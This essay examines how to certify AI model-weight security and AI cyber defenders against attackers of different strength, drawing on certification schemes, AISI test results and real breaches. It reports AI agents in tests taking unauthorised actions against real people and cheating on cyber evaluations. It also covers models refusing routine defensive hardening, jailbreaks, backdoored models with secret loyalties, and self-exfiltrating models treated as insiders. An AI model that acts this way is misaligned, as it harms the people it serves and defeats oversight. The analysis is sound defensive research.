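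Laboratories have only begun to account for AI agents when estimating how long it takes to find a flaw. *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform* (O'Donoghue, 2026) lists them as a "new topic" for these estimates. O'Donoghue chairs a group of attack specialists at GlobalPlatform, an industry body for secure chips and the software on them.

The grade also depends on what the attacker gains. ENISA generally gives no points for the second phase if the first has already revealed a master key that opens every card. If the original attack had revealed such a key, it would score 14 and the card would get no rating, although the attacker did the same work. Model weights resemble the master key, since a thief who has copied them once doesn't need to repeat the attack.

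Certification can also take account of how quickly people respond to an attack. ENISA describes a card that has its own key and that the bank cancels within days of a reported loss. An attack that takes a week to extract the key is then "not practical", and the card rates High against it. If the bank took a month to cancel cards, the same attack might be worth doing. Response time also matters for an AI defender that has to wait for approval, so its rating would have to specify the longest wait assumed.

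### Target, capability and achieved levels

The IEC 62443 standards, for industrial control systems in places such as factories and waterworks, deal more directly with the difference between a product and its installation. They have four security levels. Level 1 covers accidents and casual misuse. Level 2 covers deliberate attacks using simple means and few resources. Levels 3 and 4 cover deliberate attacks using sophisticated means, with moderate resources at level 3 and extensive resources at level 4. These levels differ from RAND's SL1 to SL5, although both schemes use the abbreviation "SL".

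A site can have three different levels at once. The target level is what the owner decides it needs. The capability level is what a product can provide if somebody installs and configures it properly. The achieved level is what the site actually has.

For example, a water company sets a target of level 3 for its pumps and buys an AI monitor with a level 3 capability. Its engineers worry that the monitor could interfere with the pumps, so they connect it to only half of the controllers. The monitor still has a level 3 capability, but the achieved level at an unmonitored controller might be 1, because an intruder could use a simple method there.

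The five kinds of restriction fit this scheme quite well. Missing skills and refusals lower an AI defender's capability level, while limited permissions and required approval mostly lower its achieved level. Vetting determines whether the customer can buy the more capable version. A seller could honestly advertise a capability level, but only the customer could claim an achieved level.

IEC 62443 can also express a level as seven numbers, one for each group of requirements. The groups include checking users' identities, limiting what users can do, and responding to events in time. An AI monitor that only watches for intruders would contribute mainly to the last group. Its seller could claim level 3 for that group and nothing for the others, which is more informative than calling the whole product "level 3".

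### Attacking a bank with its permission

Financial regulators test the level of security a bank has achieved by having someone attack it. The Bank of England introduced its scheme, CBEST, in 2014, and the European Central Bank followed with TIBER-EU in 2018. Both begin with intelligence about who is likely to attack that bank, and how. A red team then uses those methods against the bank's live systems. Only a few people at the bank know about the test, so the security staff respond as they would to a real intruder.

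This would be a good test of a restricted AI defender, because it includes the people who have to approve its actions. A laboratory that examined only the software would miss any delay those people cause.

A TIBER-EU test has limits as a source of ratings. It has no pass mark, because its purpose is to help the bank improve. The red team also has to obey the law and finish on schedule. If it gets stuck, the few people who know about the test can give it help, such as a working login, to make up for the months that a real attacker might spend getting one. The result then shows more about what happens after an attacker gets in than about how hard it is to get in.

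The larger problem is the number of tests. EU rules require selected financial firms to have a test of this kind at least every three years. One failed attack is weak evidence for a claim such as "this defence stops 95 in 100 operations". If the true figure were only 60, a single operation would still fail 60% of the time. To rule out a success rate above 5% with the usual 95% confidence, a company would need to see 59 independent operations fail in a row, since

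$$0.95^{59}\approx 0.048$$

Nobody is likely to commission 59 full red-team operations against one company, so auditors would have to combine a few realistic attacks with many smaller tests of single steps, and argue that the steps together represent a full operation.

### A checklist for SL3

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published in August 2026, gives AI companies something more detailed to audit against than RAND's 2024 definitions. It proposes 262 controls (specific protective measures, such as requiring two people to approve an action) to protect model weights from organised cybercrime and insiders. RAND adapted them from a NIST catalogue that many companies already use. They address 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible. RAND expects that a company could phase in the controls within six to 12 months.

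Two auditors should mostly agree about whether a company has followed the list, but they would probably disagree more about whether the company can "likely thwart" a crime syndicate. Following the list is evidence that it can only if the controls work as RAND expects. For example, a company that requires two people to approve every export of the weights could pass an audit that checked only for the rule, even if the second person approved whatever the first one sent.

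An AI defender could help a company carry out some of the controls, for instance by reading records that no human has time to read. But assigning an AI to a control does not make the control complete. The auditor should ask what share of suspicious records the AI detects and what happens after it detects one.

The timetable is also long compared with the pace of AI progress. A company that started in September 2026 and took the full 12 months would finish in September 2027, when attackers would have better models than those available when RAND wrote the list.

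### Building for SL5

Work on SL5 is at an earlier stage. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security engineers from AI companies. The group wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as those for buildings and chips, and leaves most of the other necessary controls for later.

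The plan relies heavily on isolation. The company's most sensitive network would have no outside connections. The weights would be in even more isolated sections called weight enclaves, each inside a single building, where only tested and digitally signed code could run. People would need the highest of five internal clearance levels to enter the secure areas without an escort, and nobody could be there alone.

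The designers also want to physically limit how fast data can leave an enclave, so that the weights can't get out quickly even if every other measure fails. In a hypothetical case, copying one terabyte of weights at a limit of 100 kilobytes per second would take about 116 days. A crime syndicate that had to finish within three months would fail, but a state that could stay hidden for years might succeed unless the company noticed the steady flow of data or replaced the model first.

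RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a narrower version of the same idea, for buildings that only run finished models. The design divides the system into separate parts and joins some of them with data diodes, devices that let data through in only one direction. It also uses formal methods, which are mathematical proofs that a component meets its specification. RAND argues that such centres can be built today with proven technology, whereas in 2024 it considered SL5 out of reach. The two claims are compatible if the new one applies only to running finished models, which can be done without most of the access that researchers need to train them. RAND still recommends detailed design and prototypes as the next step, so no test results support the new claim yet.

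Both designs would restrict an AI defender even if its developer had not. RAND's data centres have fixed software and few connections, and RAND accepts that this will make them unsuitable for many uses. In the task force's weight enclaves, an AI that wrote a repair couldn't install it until it had been tested and signed. At this level, the restrictions are part of the defence because they also restrict an intruder who takes over the AI.

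The SL5 draft has some serious gaps. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) likewise says companies may need support from their country's intelligence and security agencies to withstand attacks by a state. The draft also treats an AI model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out as a kind of insider, but has no measures specifically against such a model yet.

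The gap that most affects AI defenders is in screening the material they read. An attacker can hide instructions or misleading patterns in a document or code, and the draft specifically mentions inputs designed to fool AI systems that review code. Under the draft, all outside data would stay in a separate area until automated screening had checked it, and people would review whatever the screening flagged. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available screening is "insufficient against sophisticated adversaries".

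### What companies and regulators have promised

Promises about security levels are easier to find than audit results. In February 2025, Google DeepMind's safety framework began recommending RAND security levels for models that reach particular dangerous abilities. Anthropic's May 2025 standard instead listed kinds of attacker. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks signatories to define which attackers their security should stop, including insiders and non-state outside groups.

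In IEC 62443's terms, these are all targets. They are useful because naming the attackers gives an auditor something to check. But a customer who reads that a developer aims for SL3 still doesn't know which level it has achieved. Helping to write a standard is even weaker evidence of a developer's security. The SL5 draft thanks senior security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic, among others, but adds that this doesn't mean they endorse everything in it.

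*AI Integrity* (2026) recommends that NIST and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation write voluntary standards for frontier developers. The paper focuses mainly on tampering, such as planting a "backdoor" that makes a model misbehave on a secret signal, or giving it a secret loyalty to someone other than its owner. Its second level of protection corresponds to OC4 attackers and its third to OC5.

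A buyer of an AI defender should want it rated against tampering as well as theft. A company could store its defender's weights so securely that nobody ever copied them and still be running a model that somebody had trained to ignore a particular intruder.

### Can a certificate keep up with an AI defender?

Certification normally applies to one version of a product, which is a problem even for ordinary software. O'Donoghue notes that makers often can't update smartcards, while connected devices get regular patches. He also notes that the smartcard evaluation method concentrates on physical attacks and hardly considers attacks that combine several flaws. Laboratories use it for other products partly because there are few accepted alternatives.

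Certifiers already recognise that their evidence goes out of date. The Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Scheme Note 22* (2022) calls for a new search of public flaw databases if 30 days or more have passed between the first search and the final report. An AI defender could also change during those 30 days in ways that a flaw database would not show. Its developer might retrain it, change what it refuses to do, or connect it to a new tool, and its owner might give it more permissions.

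The best reply is to rate the whole system with the AI in it, as the bank tests do. A good system could then earn a high rating with a mediocre AI. For example, a physical limit on outgoing data could give a slow defender several weeks to notice a theft.

Smartcard testing offers one way to make this affordable. When a maker puts a new application on a chip that already has a certificate, the laboratory tests the combination without retesting the chip itself. ENISA estimates that this takes one to three person-months at the most demanding level. If an AI defender changed every month and needed the same effort each time, testing would take 12 to 36 person-months a year, or one to three full-time testers. A large AI company could easily afford that, but a hospital probably couldn't and would have to rely on the developer's tests, which might not reflect the hospital's permissions and staff.

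To rate the whole system, assessors still need to know what happens when the AI fails. Suppose testers run the same 20 attacks three times. The defence stops 18 with the AI working, 14 with it switched off, and 9 when the testers control it. The score of 18 is fair for amateurs who can't take over the AI. For a state that probably can, the right score may be 9, in which case the company would have been better off without the AI. Assessors therefore shouldn't use one test score to rate a defence against several tiers. Tighter permissions for the AI would probably lower the 18 a little and raise the 9, so they could reduce the defence's rating against weak attackers and improve it against strong ones.

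### Why no audit can test OC5

The most obvious problem is that testing involves far less effort than the attacks it is meant to cover. ENISA expects the testing of a new smartcard chip to take about three person-months at the most demanding level. An OC4 operation with 100 people for a year takes 1,200 person-months, or 400 times as much. An OC5 operation with 1,000 people for two years takes 24,000, or 8,000 times as much. A serious test of an AI company would be bigger than a smartcard test, but nobody will spend $1 billion on one to match an attacker's budget.

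ENISA allows laboratories to save some of this effort by using test cards whose secret keys they already know, which can turn a very long search into a short one. The evaluator then estimates how hard the attack would be without that help. An AI company could similarly give its testers the source code, an employee's password and access to its internal network. This might reproduce much of what an OC4 team achieves in a year, at least for digital attacks.

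Testing against a stated attacker wouldn't reproduce knowledge that the testers don't have. FMV, the Swedish defence agency that runs the country's certification body, observes that evaluators typically won't recognise a flaw as a possible weakness if exploiting it takes very high attack potential. Government hackers could do better, but an agency that showed a company its best unpublished methods would risk losing them.

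The scoring's top bands also start too low to separate the most capable attackers. ENISA's top band for time starts at four months, and by O'Donoghue's account the most expensive class of equipment starts at about €200,000. An OC4 operation and an OC5 operation could both get the maximum score for time and equipment, although the OC5 operation may cost a hundred times as much. A "High" rating therefore means that an attack is very difficult by a testing laboratory's standards, not that a leading state would fail.

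At OC5, an audit can still check protections whose strength doesn't depend much on the attacker's skill. If the only cable out of a building carries 100 kilobytes per second, even a brilliant hacker can't send data through it any faster. Inspectors can measure the cable, and mathematicians can check a proof about the device at the end of it. They still have to assume that there is no second cable, that the device matches its design, and that no employee carries the weights out on a disk. The second assumption was false for eight years in the case of the typewriters the Soviets bugged.

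## Controlled tests of AI attackers and AI defenders

An AI model can attack the same practice network 59 times for a modest sum, while nobody will pay for 59 red-team operations against one company. Testers can also reset the network after each attempt, which a bank can't do with its live systems. Most of these tests have measured attackers, and a few have measured defenders. Raters most need to know how a restricted AI defender performs against attackers at several levels of strength, but no published test seems to have measured this.

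### A scale that stops at "expert"

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, grades hacking tasks by the skill and experience a person would need. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, apprentice tasks require less than a year of experience and expert tasks typically require more than ten years. "Technical non-expert" is below apprentice, and "practitioner" is between apprentice and expert. The scale has no level for state attackers.

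Most of the tasks are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. The best models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice tasks in late 2023 and about half two years later. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that by April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of expert tasks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives later expert-level scores of 71.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview. The two models' scores differ by less than Mythos Preview's two scores do, so the difference is poor evidence that either model is better.

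An expert score is evidence about only the skill column of RAND's table. An amateur who rents a model with that score may have the skill of a syndicate member for the length of a task, but still doesn't have nine colleagues or a million dollars. The tasks are also short. The longest takes a person 12 hours, while ten criminals each working 160 hours a month for three months would put in 4,800 hours, 400 times as much.

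The scale also no longer separates the strongest models. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, even with a tight limit on how much text it could process. A model with a syndicate's skill and one with a spy agency's unpublished methods could both score near the maximum.

The scale alone is informative up to about OC2, where an attacker's main asset is skill. The score is less useful for defenders at every tier. A model that can break into practice systems can probably also find flaws in its owner's software, but these tasks don't test whether it would notice someone using a stolen password.

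Murray and colleagues estimated AI's help to attackers from test scores, but they call capability tests "an imperfect proxy" for risk. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that Mythos has since completed every task in Cybench, one of the two tests they used, so any further progress by attackers won't show up in that score.

### An attack in 32 steps

Real attackers have to connect many small successes. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that capture-the-flag exercises test this badly because they mostly use one operating system and a handful of machines that can all reach each other, with few false leads and rarely any monitoring. AISI therefore built "cyber ranges", practice networks that a model has to work its way through.

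The test with the most results is The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines in four separate sections. A complete attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network.

| Model | Reported | Complete attacks | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 22 |
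| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | Not stated |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | Not stated |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | July 2026 | Not stated | 11 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | July 2026 | 1 of 10 | 17 |
| Most capable US models | July 2026 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 | 28.5 |

The July figures come from a joint assessment by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026). By July, four publicly released closed models had completed the attack, though none had done so before April.

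Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate. With six successes, the true rate could plausibly be from 26% to 88%, and with three, from 7% to 65%. The rise from three to six between the two versions of Mythos Preview could therefore be luck, although Epoch AI, a research organisation, also considers the newer version much stronger. Some early comparisons used the older version without making that clear. A rating that assumes attackers have "Mythos Preview" would need to name the version.

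The seven failed attempts by Mythos Preview's first version still averaged about 18 steps, more than half of the attack. This follows from its average of 22 steps over all ten attempts, since the three complete attacks account for 96 of the 220 total steps. Whether stopping an attack at that point counts as a successful defence depends on what the company was protecting and where in the network it was kept.

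Scores from different ranges aren't comparable. In *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% success rate on another set of ranges, but it never finished The Last Ones. No model completed AISI's second range, an industrial network called Cooling Tower, until May 2026, when the newer Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

Kimi K3's single success may matter more to most defenders than the other models' higher scores, because its developer, Moonshot AI, planned to let anyone download it. AISI separately found that leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. It cautioned that this doesn't predict whether open models will match the more recent jump by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Still, a company that wants its rating against amateurs to stay valid for a year should probably assume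 that amateurs will get models close to today's best.

### What the missing defenders would change

AISI's ranges have no security staff or defensive software, and a model is not penalized for setting off an alarm. Ghanem said in February 2025 that the ranges would include defensive tools, and that the first thing he would want to check was probably whether a model could avoid monitoring. Seventeen months later, AISI still listed the lack of defensive tools as a limitation. No post AISI had listed by late October 2026 announces a result from a defended range. Ghanem suggested that good ranges are rare partly because the people able to build them are busy defending real networks.

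Even a weak defender could change the results a great deal. Suppose a model completes the attack 60% of the time when nobody is watching. Now add a defender that has a 5% chance of noticing and stopping the intruder at each of the 32 steps. If those chances are independent, the model succeeds with probability

$$0.60\times0.95^{32}\approx0.12$$

A defender with only a 1% chance per step would reduce the figure to about 43%. The 5% and 1% are invented, and a real attacker would probably take more care if somebody were watching. But 6 out of 10 should not be read as the chance that this model gets through a company's defences. AISI more cautiously concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it is inside, and that these tests don't show how it would do against a well-defended one.

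The range informs ratings up to OC2, since a lone professional could do 20 hours of work in a few days. It also covers the phase of an OC3 operation between getting in and taking over. It doesn't cover how the attackers got in, and a syndicate with several months would have time to wait for the security staff to make a mistake.

### Amateurs with chatbots, then agents on their own

AISI also funded a test with human attackers. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) gave 157 people hacking challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. Half had AI tools such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the rest worked without AI. Participants ranged from novices to people with technical backgrounds, making this one of the few tests that distinguish attackers by skill.

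The AI made little measurable difference. On the easiest of three attack chains, it raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technical participants, but the effects on completing whole attacks were generally not statistically significant. Hardly anyone finished the harder chains, with or without AI. Novices who completed a challenge worked 2.2 times as fast with AI, although this result wasn't significant either.

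The finding was out of date within months. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code, a publicly available AI agent, on the same challenges, using models current in April 2026. It solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Human participants had been allowed eight hours. The operator gave Claude Code simple instructions that showed no real knowledge of hacking and stepped in mainly when it got stuck.

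The agent in this comparison used newer models and could also run commands itself, so it is hard to know how much each change contributed. That hardly matters for a company planning its defences, since an amateur can now get both together.

Sperisen and colleagues also saw one model use progress that a different model had made on the same target. Testers therefore have to clean the target properly between attempts, and companies that only partly repair a system after a break-in may make the next attack easier.

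Both tests are informative about OC1 but less so about OC2, because the participants were below expert level and the targets were vulnerable systems with no active defense. Still, a rating against amateurs based on what people could do in January 2026 would have been wrong by April, well before the yearly review planned under most schemes.

### Finding and fixing flaws

The best-known test of AI defenders is the AI Cyber Challenge, run by DARPA, the American military's research agency. In the final, whose results DARPA announced in August 2025, seven teams' AI systems had to find and patch flaws in widely used open-source software without human help. The organisers had planted flaws in the code, so they knew what the systems should find.

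Together, the systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted and produced patches for 11 real ones. DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task.

These results are encouraging, but they combine the work of seven systems, and a company would normally run one. The systems also did not patch a fifth of the planted flaws they found, so Garfinkel and Dafoe's assumption that every flaw found is fixed would have overstated the defence. The price of $152 a task is also attractive to attackers, since an OC1 budget of $1,000 would pay for six tasks.

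The challenge's results are useful for ratings up to OC3, but only for software flaws. A patch also stops a state that relied on the same flaw, but the organisers could plant only the kinds of flaw they already knew about, and an OC5 team may use others. The contest also had no attackers, so it didn't show how many flaws an attacker would have needed to get in.

Results were worse on a harder test by Turing, a company that sells training data and tests to AI developers. Turing gave six AI models and configurations 200 security tasks, with three attempts at each. To pass, the AI had to produce a secure patch that left the software working, an attack that testers could reproduce, or an investigation backed by evidence. The best, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 31.5% on average. Every attempt failed on 72 of the tasks, and only two tasks were solved by all six.

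The low scores partly reflect how strict the marking was. Turing found that the models often recognised the problem but failed one of the other requirements. A correct diagnosis with a faulty patch is still useful to a human security team that checks the AI's work, but an AI that repairs systems on its own could take a working service offline by applying that patch. The six models together solved 128 tasks (64%) at least once, so a company might get more from several models than from one, if it could tell which answers were right.

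Turing's benchmark has no attacker, so it can't by itself support a rating against any tier. It is also a commercial company's own test, so independent replication would be useful.

In July 2026, AISI described a more practical, two-week exercise in which its staff used several AI models to look for mistakes in the security settings of a staging copy of its research platform. They found and fixed several mistakes, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. RAND's scores suggest that this kind of work should help against every tier. However, the exercise doesn't provide the percentage a rating would need, because nobody knows how many mistakes the models missed or how many the staff would have found without them.

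### When AI agents attack and defend at the same time

Contests between AI agents come closer to the situation that a rating describes. Balassone and colleagues (2025) ran 23 such contests, in which each side had to protect its own machine while attacking the other's. The defenders patched a flaw 54.3% of the time and the attackers got in 28.3% of the time, so defence looks clearly easier on these figures.

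The defenders' advantage disappeared when Balassone and colleagues counted success more strictly. Defenders patched the flaw and kept the service running 23.9% of the time. They did both and kept out every intruder 15.2% of the time. Neither figure differed significantly from the attackers' success rate. The same defenders in the same matches therefore scored 54% or 15%, depending on what the organisers counted as success.

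The stricter figures are the better guide for a company, which has to keep its web shop running while protecting it. They are also what one would expect from a defender with few restrictions, because an agent that can change anything on its machine can quickly break the service as well as fix a flaw. Requiring a person to approve each patch might lower the first score and raise the second, but Balassone and colleagues didn't test that.

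These contests can support ratings no higher than OC2. The attackers were AI agents about as capable as the defenders, and they competed in small matches with far less money and preparation time than a syndicate would have. Twenty-three matches are also too few to distinguish defenders whose true scores are close.

### Measuring the restrictions themselves

Refusals are the only restriction that researchers have measured much in cyber defence. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) tested AI models on 2,390 requests from an American competition in which student teams protect a network from professional hackers. The models refused requests containing security-sensitive words 2.72 times as often as neutrally worded requests with the same meaning. Refusal rates were highest for system hardening (closing off weak points before an attack), at 43.8%, and malware analysis, at 34.3%. The models refused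 more often when users said they had permission to do the work.

The figure for hardening is surprising. Analysing malware requires some of the knowledge needed to write it, so a cautious developer might accept some refusals there, but hardening mostly involves routine changes to settings, which are important against OC1 and OC2. A person who gets a refusal can reword the question or do the job by hand, whereas an AI agent working overnight might leave the machine unchanged. The study didn't measure how many more attacks would succeed as a result.

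Refusals also slow attackers down. In Aguirre and colleagues' experiment, half of the people with access to AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of those people needed three or more follow-up questions. The group included complete novices, and many of them evidently kept trying.

More skilled attackers can avoid refusals altogether. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes jailbreaks, which get a model to answer questions it should refuse. For every system they tried, AISI's testers found a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of request. This took an expert 10 minutes on one model and more than seven hours on another released six months later. Both tests were about biological weapons, which developers guard especially carefully, and AISI often found other subjects much easier. An OC2 professional with several weeks would have time for a seven-hour jailbreak. The answers were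 also nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

Refusals may therefore help mainly against OC1 attackers who give up easily, while hindering honest defenders at every tier. This is a reason to give vetted defenders a version of the model that refuses less. It is a weaker reason to remove refusals from the public version, because slowing down many amateurs has some value.

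The obvious experiment is to run one model with its safeguards on and then off. AISI and CAISI came close to this in July 2026. They switched off the safeguards in the American closed models to measure the most the models could do, and CAISI notes that the public versions have them on. Kimi K3 kept its safeguards but still attempted the attacks. The assessment has no matching scores for the American models with safeguards on, so it can't show how much the safeguards would have hindered an attacker. It also doesn't cover defence.

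The limited evidence on removing skills from AI models comes from biology. In October 2026, AISI reported on open-weight protein models whose developers had filtered dangerous material out of the training data. The filtering worked and left other abilities mostly intact, but further training could sometimes undo its effect. Removing hacking skills this way would probably be harder, because exploiting a flaw and fixing it require the same knowledge of how it works. None of these studies varied an AI defender's permissions or made it wait for human approval, although those are the restrictions a company can change most easily.

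### Why these tests say little about OC4 and OC5

The Last Ones represents 20 hours of expert work, compared with about 192,000 hours for an OC4 operation. A model that could keep going indefinitely might do 192,000 hours of work quickly, but success on 20 hours of work is weak evidence that a model could keep going like that. A long operation involves setbacks, changes of plan and weeks of waiting that a short test does not include.

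The tests also leave out most of the capabilities that distinguish states from other attackers. None of these ranges or contests includes a bribed employee or an altered chip, so a defender could earn a perfect score without facing either.

Unrealistic targets are a problem at every tier, but more so near the top. AISI designed The Last Ones with a route from start to finish, while an attacker in a real network doesn't know whether one exists. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security, is trying to improve on this. Its *FrontierCyber* uses real software and devices, such as phones and routers, and its *Introducing SOLVE+* describes a way to score the difficulty of a whole operation. Both should help separate OC2 attackers from OC3. They would still test only attackers, and the testers would still lack a leading state's unpublished methods.

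More realistic tests can also be dangerous. During a routine evaluation in 2026, AISI found that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In another study, it found cheating in all of its tests of cyber ability. Testers therefore have to isolate the range, which makes it less like a real company, and read the records of each attempt to check that any success was genuine.

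### A test that could support a rating

The missing experiment looks affordable, at least up to OC2. Testers could build a cyber range with ordinary security software and an AI defender, and have AI agents attack it. They would then repeat the attacks with the same defender under different restrictions, such as removing some of its skills, switching on refusals, reducing its permissions, and delaying each action to simulate human approval. They would also have to record which actions the AI took and which the security software took by itself, because otherwise the AI might be credited with the software's actions.

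Testers would need many more than ten attempts. Suppose the unrestricted defender stops 90% of attacks and a restriction lowers that to 80%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level, testers need about 200 attacks on each version. Testing five versions, including the unrestricted one, would take about 1,000 attacks for each tier of attacker. Human red teams could not run that many, but AI agents that can finish a simple challenge for a few dollars perhaps could.

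A single model will tend to try the same things across 200 attacks, so a defender could stop all 200 by blocking one method and still lose to a person who thought of something else. Using several different models would help, and so would using a few human teams.

The human teams would be essential at OC3. Testers could hire a team to carry out a few long attacks, then compare where the humans and the AI agents got stuck. If both failed at the same points, the cheaper AI attacks might be a fair substitute for a syndicate. But if the humans got through by calling the help desk for a new password, the thousand AI attacks would have missed a method that a syndicate could use.

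## The record of real attacks and of AI defenders in service

Real attacks include the bribes, long waits and careless mistakes that controlled tests leave out. They are also harder to classify, because attackers rarely disclose their staffing or budgets. Placing a real attack on RAND's scale usually means guessing these inputs from what the attackers did.

### From a lone engineer to a crime syndicate

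In March 2019, Paige Thompson, a software engineer working alone, copied the personal data of about 100 million Americans and 6 million Canadians from the bank Capital One. She found the bank by scanning many companies' rented cloud servers for one mistake in their security settings. She had worked until 2016 for Amazon, which runs the cloud service, but had no inside access to the bank. A jury convicted her in 2022. She fits OC2 well, as one broadly capable person with her own tools who took whatever the scan turned up.

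AI lets OC2 attackers reach more victims. Amazon reported in February 2026 that a Russian-speaking person or small group had used commercial AI tools to get into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries within about five weeks. They relied on weak passwords and exposed login pages, and tended to move on when a target was better protected. This is decent evidence that ordinary precautions still work against OC2 attackers, at least those who aren't after a particular company.

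In May 2026, Google reported the first confirmed case of criminals using AI to build a working zero-day attack, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026). The flaw was in a popular system administration tool and let the group bypass two-factor authentication (the second check, such as a code sent to a phone). The group planned to use the attack on many victims at once, but their own errors probably hindered them. Google told the tool's maker, which has since issued a patch.

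This operation is hard to place because the zero-day points to OC3, but RAND puts indiscriminate attacks at OC2, and this one targeted anybody who used the tool. OC3 is the safer label for a defender, since a company that had fixed every known flaw would still have been exposed. Google has withheld most of the details, so we can't tell from this case whether an AI defender would have noticed the attack.

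The Conti gang's attack on Ireland's public health service in 2021 is a better-documented OC3 operation. Conti was a ransomware business with dozens of paid staff, and it spent eight weeks in the network before it encrypted the files and forced hospitals to cancel appointments. The consultancy PwC, which reviewed the attack for the health service, found that antivirus software detected two of the gang's tools on the first infected computer within two weeks. The health service had set the software to monitor rather than block, and the gang carried on for another six weeks.

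The antivirus program was a restricted defender because it could detect the attack but had no permission to block it. Permission to disconnect one computer might have been enough to stop the attack at that point, although a gang with months to work could have tried again.

### An employee who copied trade secrets

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than 2,000 pages of trade secrets about the company's AI chips and supercomputers to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. During that time he was building his own technology business in China. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven counts of theft of trade secrets.

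Ding belongs with the insiders in OC3. The espionage verdict means the jury believed he intended or knew the theft would benefit the Chinese government, but prosecutors did not claim that an intelligence service had planted him at Google. If one had, the operation would belong at OC4 or above, even though the copying might have looked the same to anyone watching Google's network.

According to prosecutors, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google office to make it seem that he was at work when he was in China. An AI monitor could have detected that the badge was in use in California while Ding was abroad, but only if it had permission to read door records together with travel or login records. Many employees would reasonably object to that access.

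### State operations

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers had used its Claude model to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic had "high confidence" that the group worked for the Chinese state. Claude did 80–90% of the work, and people stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. The group got into a small number of its targets. It had to check Claude's claims, because Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work.

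RAND ranks the operation rather than its sponsor, so state sponsorship suggests OC4 but doesn't establish it. The group relied mostly on freely available hacking tools, which would put it in Tier I or II on the Defense Science Board's scale, and it divided its effort among 30 targets. Judged by effort per target, the campaign may have been closer to OC3. A company that kept these attackers out therefore shouldn't claim to have stopped an OC4 operation.

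The SolarWinds operation is a clearer example of OC4. In 2020, Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, hid malicious code in an update to SolarWinds' network software. About 18,000 customers received the update, and the SVR then spied on nine American federal agencies and about 100 companies. The level is still uncertain, because Microsoft's president guessed that more than 1,000 engineers had worked on the attack, which would match the headcount of OC5.

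Stuxnet is the best public candidate for an OC5 attack. Security researchers discovered this computer worm in 2010, after it had probably destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Journalists have traced it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has officially admitted to it. The worm used four zero-days, reached machines that had no internet connection, and showed the operators normal readings while it damaged the centrifuges.

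Stuxnet appears to have been an OC5 operation, although nobody has published its budget. It took several years of work, expertise in unrelated fields and detailed knowledge of a secret site. The security firm Symantec estimated that five to ten core developers could have written it in about six months, and those figures alone would put the operation at OC3. The estimate doesn't include the testers and managers, the spies who learned how the plant worked, or the centrifuges that the attackers must have practised on. Symantec later found signs that work had begun by 2005.

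### How the victims found out

The table lists the attacks for which there is a public account of the discovery.

| Attack | Closest level | How long it went unnoticed | What gave it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital One | OC2 | Four months | An email from a stranger who had come across the data online |
| Irish health service | OC3, syndicate | Two weeks, then six more in which nobody acted | Antivirus software |
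| Google trade secrets | OC3, insider | About a year and a half | A talk that Ding gave in Beijing as head of his own company |
| AI-run espionage | OC3 or OC4 | Not published | Anthropic's monitoring of its own model |
| SolarWinds | OC4 | About nine months | A second phone on a security firm employee's account |
| Stuxnet | OC5 | At least a year | A customer's computer that kept restarting |

Spotting a second phone on an account requires records, some idea of what is normal, and someone to ask the employee about it, but no hacking skill. An AI defender with no offensive knowledge could do much of this work. At Capital One, a program that could only check settings and write a report might have prevented the theft, provided someone read the report.

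However, this list is biased towards attacks that left an obvious clue. RAND's experts said that most well-resourced state attacks never become public, and Stuxnet is famous mainly because it spread beyond its target. Quieter operations may have left nothing that a restricted AI or anyone else would have noticed.

The record can't show how any AI defender performs against OC5 operations. No company has published a case in which its AI faced one. A company could honestly report five years without an OC5 intrusion even if it had missed one, because its records would look the same as if it had stopped the attackers.

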